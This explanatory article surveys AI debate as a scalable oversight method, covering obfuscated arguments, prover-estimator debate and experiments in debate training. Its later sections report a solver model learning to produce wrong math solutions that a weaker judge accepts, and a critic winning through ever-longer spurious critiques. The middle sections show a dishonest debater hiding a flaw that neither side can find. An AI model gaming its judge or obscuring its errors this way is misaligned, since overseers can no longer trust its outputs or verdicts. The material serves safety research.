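A debater may know that the other side is wrong but be unable to say where. The original theory avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is too, and Bob points to a wrong one. They divide that half again, and so on, until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.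 For a number with 300 binary digits, this takes about 300 rounds. But Bob has to know which count is wrong each time, and no real computer could count that many primes.

A dishonest debater can exploit this limit with an obfuscated argument, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. The dishonest one claims that it is, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. At least one assertion must be false, but finding out which requires factoring the number, which common encryption methods rely on being infeasible. The opponent can only guess, and has to guess again at every further split. To the judge, the false case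 looks as good as a true one. The problem also arose by itself in Barnes's experiments with people.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed an earlier remedy in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their protocols let an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But debaters must write out the entire argument in a form people could check, which removes most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

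Prover-estimator debate changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator doesn't look for the flaw. It gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue, and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn. It earns a reward if the new estimates contradict the old one in the direction it predicted, in proportion to the size of the gap.
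5. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimate.

With one flaw hidden among ten subclaims, the estimator can rate each one 90% likely to be true. The prover can't find the flaw either, so it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the reward is small. The prover can therefore no longer win by hiding a flaw that neither side can find.

An honest prover can count on winning only under two assumptions. It must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be stable:

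P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest probability that any one subclaim is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof with 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000 if an error in any step would invalidate it.

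A prover defending a true answer loses if the only arguments for it are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol provides no way to distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one. The other guarantee, that an estimator can match a dishonest prover on average, doesn't require stable arguments. They suggest using proof-checking software for fragile arguments such as mathematical proofs.

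Stable arguments also make training faster. If the opponent challenges one of ten subclaims at random at each of five levels, it finds a single flaw once in 100,000 debates. With a ρ of 4, the new protocol needs on the order of 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates to produce a useful signal.

The theory is not yet ready for practical use. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten. An argument with a ρ of 4 gains nothing from the method unless it has more than four subclaims, but each additional subclaim multiplies that factor by eight. The guarantees also hold only on average, not for each question. The paper reports no experiments, and its main theorem had to be corrected because the first version defined stability wrongly.

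### Training with debate

Most of the language models in these experiments had not been trained to debate. The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, where the prospect of being exposed is supposed to discourage them from making false claims.

The 2024 self-play study trained a model to debate copies of itself and rewarded it only for winning. This training made the model a stronger debater and still raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a model as a consultant brought no such gain. These findings fit the earlier results on persuasiveness.

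*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate leads a model to give better answers. In the usual method, a model solves math problems and is rewarded whenever a weaker model judges its solution correct. The solver eventually learns to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepts, a failure called reward hacking. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which is rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver doesn't get.

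Under the usual method, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% under the usual method. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the usual method and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

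A critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or not, so its objections were worthless as evidence. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training probably produces judge hacking by default without such a restriction. The limit also keeps an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

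Other results from 2026 are mixed. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics and found that solutions improved, but critics learned to win with spurious objections. They used easier problems, most of which their model could solve at the start, so they restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Gould and colleagues simulated training by selecting the best of several critiques. They found that adding a critic made judges more accurate, but optimizing the critic improved accuracy only slightly more.
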